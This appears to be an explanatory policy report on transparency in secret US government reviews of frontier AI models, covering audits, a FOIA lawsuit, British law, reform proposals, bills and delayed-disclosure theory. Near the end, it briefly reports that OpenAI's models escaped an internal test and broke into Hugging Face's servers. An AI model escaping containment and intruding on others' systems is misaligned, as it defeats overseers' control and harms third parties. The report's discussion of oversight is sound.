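The GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users to test four AI products covertly, so they needed no access to secrets. Auditing the NSA's classified tests would be much harder. The GAO has a broad legal right to see agencies' records, but intelligence agencies have long resisted it. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, they must cooperate with the auditors, but generally not on "core" activities such as collecting and analysing intelligence. NSA officials could argue that their tests reveal hacking techniques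 and belong in that category.

The auditors would have a better chance with the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Without seeing the test questions, they could examine how long officials took to review each model and whether officials treated companies alike. The GAO often publishes one version of a report and keeps another for readers with clearance, so it could tell the public about the procedure. But it works slowly compared with the pace of AI development, and its report on the four products came out months after the tests.

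Private auditors may soon check AI companies on the public's behalf, but they would not check the government's findings about those companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Scientists with clearance

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the American government since 1960. Many hold high security clearances, and the group chooses its own members. In 2006 it reviewed the nuclear weapons laboratories' secret data on how plutonium ages. In its published summary, JASON concluded that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 100 years, far longer than the earlier official estimate of 45 to 60. Congress could use that conclusion when it debated whether to pay for new cores, even though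 the public could not see the data behind it.

A similar review could work well for the NSA's tests of AI models or for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. JASON's members could judge whether a test measures what officials think it does, which few legislators could do. The group's main weakness is that it depends on the government for its questions, its money and permission to publish. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency stopped funding JASON after the group refused members the agency had picked, and in 2019 the Pentagon tried to end its contract. Both times another government office took over the funding.

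JASON has studied AI, but its best-known AI report, from 2017, was unclassified and is badly out of date. In that report, JASON judged that artificial general intelligence was getting more attention than progress toward it deserved.

The National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, can also form committees of cleared experts. They normally have to publish at least a summary of their advice, which makes a study harder to suppress. In their main report on AI and biological weapons, from March 2025, they judged that AI tools could not yet design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, using a known virus as a template. This does not contradict the Academies' judgment, but a committee that takes a year or more to report will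 struggle to keep up with such research.

### The lawsuit over the unpublished rules

People without special access can ask for government records and sue if officials refuse. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request records on the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. It sent the requests to two White House offices, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

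The White House's cyber office replied on 17 August that it would need more than the usual 20 working days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce Department did not answer the group's request for faster handling. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal court in Washington and asked for an injunction to speed up their responses.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the companies taking part and the criteria for giving anyone early access to a model. It argues that this information could be out of date within weeks, because officials apply the rules again to each new model. It says it is not seeking classified information, and it leaves out the secret tests and thresholds.

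The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. According to Marcus, the pages revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories. These included the framework, the trusted partners who get early access to models, and the terms companies had accepted to join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

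On 30 October the cyber office, writing for all four defendants, refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group, although that agreement may only have set a timetable. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and concluded that they could not reasonably separate out even part of a page for release.

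| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding | How convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity law; privilege | Weak, since officials had called it unclassified and it is a finished policy |
| Draft of an executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege | Fairly strong for a draft that discusses legal questions |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity law; commercial confidentiality | Mixed, since the names came from companies' customer lists |

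The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. Officials could have classified the framework after calling it unclassified in August. American rules allow this even after someone has asked for a document, if a senior official takes part and the government has not already released it. But the letter refers to "grave damage" from disclosure, which is the standard for neither Secret ("serious" damage) nor Top Secret ("exceptionally grave" damage).

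The other grounds have problems too. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and it is not obvious why it would cover rules the government wrote. Privilege protects officials' private discussions before a decision, but usually stops covering a document once they adopt it as policy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that the cyber office and the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege.

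Even while refusing, the government revealed that the framework is only seven pages long. It also listed just one record about its legal authority, the draft executive order. The Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue, may have other legal advice, but the list gives no evidence that the review has a firm basis in law.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no court seems to have ruled since. The government will normally have to justify its claims to a judge, who can read the documents in private. Judges do not always defer to officials on national security. In a September 2025 case summarised by the Department of Justice, a judge in the same court found that ODNI had offered "little more than boilerplate language" about intelligence methods. The judge also repeated the established principle that deference does not mean acquiescence. After such rulings,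 agencies often write a better explanation instead of releasing the document, so Protect Democracy could win an early ruling and still not see the framework for months.

The refusal came twelve weeks after the request, which was quick by American standards, probably because the group sued. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process simple requests.

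### What British law exempts

British law treats secrets differently depending on where they came from. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts anything that MI5, MI6, GCHQ or certain other bodies supplied, and anything that relates to them, however strong the public interest in releasing it. The Intelligence and Security Committee is one of these bodies, so nobody can use the Act to find out what it was told. Section 24 covers other information that the government needs to withhold for national security, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it, and the Information Commissioner or a tribunal can overrule them.

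AISI is not on the list in section 23, so someone who asked for its testing procedures could argue that the public interest favours release. American law does not allow that argument once officials have properly classified a document. Even in Britain, a request for the intelligence behind Annex B would almost certainly fail, and AISI could not release anything that GCHQ had contributed to its tests.

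### What reformers want published

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the most detailed proposals for the American review. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some of the testing should be secret. The proposals would require officials to:

- publish the kinds of ability that make a model subject to review and the standard of evidence, while keeping the tests themselves secret;
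- set a maximum length for reviews, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power;
- end each review with one of five decisions (release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law) and give written reasons;
- let the developer appeal to a different government authority;
- publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and send Congress an unclassified summary;
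- tell the public promptly when a review leads to a restriction.

If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. After repeated failures, the scheme could lapse unless legislators renewed it.

Export controls offer a precedent. For decades the American government has published the encryption key lengths and chip performance figures that make a product subject to them, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Because the figures are public, a company can work out its obligations before it builds anything.

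The comparison is imperfect because anyone can measure the length of an encryption key, while a model's measured hacking ability depends on the test. The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure and is known in advance, so several laws and bills use it as a threshold. But De Mooy points out that further training can make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold, and that developers can stay just under it. Nvidia did the same with chips after the United States published limits on exports to China in 2022. It designed slower versions of its best chips to fit under the limits, and officials had to tighten the rules a year later. A threshold would probably need frequent revision whether it was published or secret.

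### Objections from officials and developers

Officials say they are keeping the framework private for national security reasons and because it is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. The second reason is weak, because governments often publish rules and then amend them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, said there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

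Yearly figures could also expose individual developers. If the NSA reviewed four models and delayed one, journalists would quickly guess which, and the developer might lose customers over a problem it had already fixed. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing late or grouping outcomes, but they could not remove it because so few companies build such models. Written reasons might give away a hacking technique, so the government could give the full reasons only to company staff with clearance and a shorter version to everyone else.

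Developers want to protect their trade secrets and customer lists, and to avoid delays. The reviews are voluntary, so a company that feared bad publicity could stop taking part. This is the best practical argument against publishing the results, but it would be much weaker if Congress made the reviews compulsory.

Some developers also want the courts to have a larger role. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers a real hearing, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

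### What the bills would require

Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

| Bill | Status | What developers would have to disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it | Critical safety incidents and assessments of their models | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
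| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Enough to win approval before releasing an advanced model | The Commerce regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The models and work that government evaluators see inside the companies | The Commerce regulator |

All three would give the government more information, but not necessarily the public. According to PolicyRisk, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have exempted assessment reports and their supporting material from FOIA, so a group like Protect Democracy could not have obtained them by suing. Developers could also have left sensitive details out of other documents while sending the regulator full copies.

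That version was more open than the president's order in one way, because it stated which models it covered. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so any developer could have worked out whether the law applied. The bill would also have created a confidential channel for reporting incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that members of the public could have used the channel too, but that the bill did not protect whistleblowers. An engineer who reported a dangerous test result hidden by their employer might therefore have lost their job.

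The MONITOR Act would go furthest in formalising what the administration already seems to do. A licensing system usually produces written decisions that a company can challenge, which would be better than informal pressure. The SAFE AI Act would give the government the closest view of unreleased models, because its evaluators would not have to rely on what companies chose to report. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

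### Does later disclosure make secrecy more believable?

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in a 2012 article and a 2014 book, *Democracy Declassified*, that strong oversight can make secrecy work better. In his account, a government needs secrecy to deal with foreign threats but can also use it to hide mistakes and abuses. Citizens who cannot tell which is happening may refuse to support justified policies.

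Colaresi's solution is to let a legislature, a court or the press eventually reveal what officials did. The prospect of exposure gives officials more reason to behave well now and citizens more reason to trust them in the meantime. The overseers need real power to disclose, because officials have no reason to fear exposure if the executive can block publication indefinitely.

He tested the argument by comparing democracies' legislative powers to investigate, freedom-of-information laws and press freedom. He found that those with stronger oversight did better in international disputes, and that in Europe stronger oversight was associated with more public support for defence spending. These results count against the common assumption that oversight weakens a country in a crisis. They do not prove that oversight caused the success, because countries with strong oversight may also have more capable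 governments or more reliable allies. The evidence also comes from military disputes, which are very different from testing AI models.

Existing oversight of secret AI findings is weak by Colaresi's standard. The British prime minister can cut material from the Intelligence and Security Committee's reports, and the US Senate has never used its power to release secrets against the president's wishes. The usual timetable for releasing secrets is also too slow for AI. American officials normally mark a secret for release within ten years, and can often keep it for 25. Knowing how well a 2026 model could hack will be of little use by 2036, and many of the officials who tested it will have left government.

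A shorter delay could work. After OpenAI's models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company published a 37-page report on 26 August. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Roughly six weeks after the breach, outsiders could see what had gone wrong and start to fix similar weaknesses. However, OpenAI chose to invite both groups to investigate, and another company might not.

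The right delay before publication depends on the secret. An informant may need protection for life, and the details of a cryptographic weakness should stay secret until most organisations have replaced the affected systems. The overall result of a hacking test loses its sensitivity much faster. The best downloadable models catch up with the leading ones within months, and after that, hiding what a leading model could do protects very little. Officials could be required to publish such results within a year unless an independent panel agreed to an extension. That would be too late for a hospital deciding whether to buy a new model, but soon enough to embarrass an official who had exaggerated or hidden the danger.
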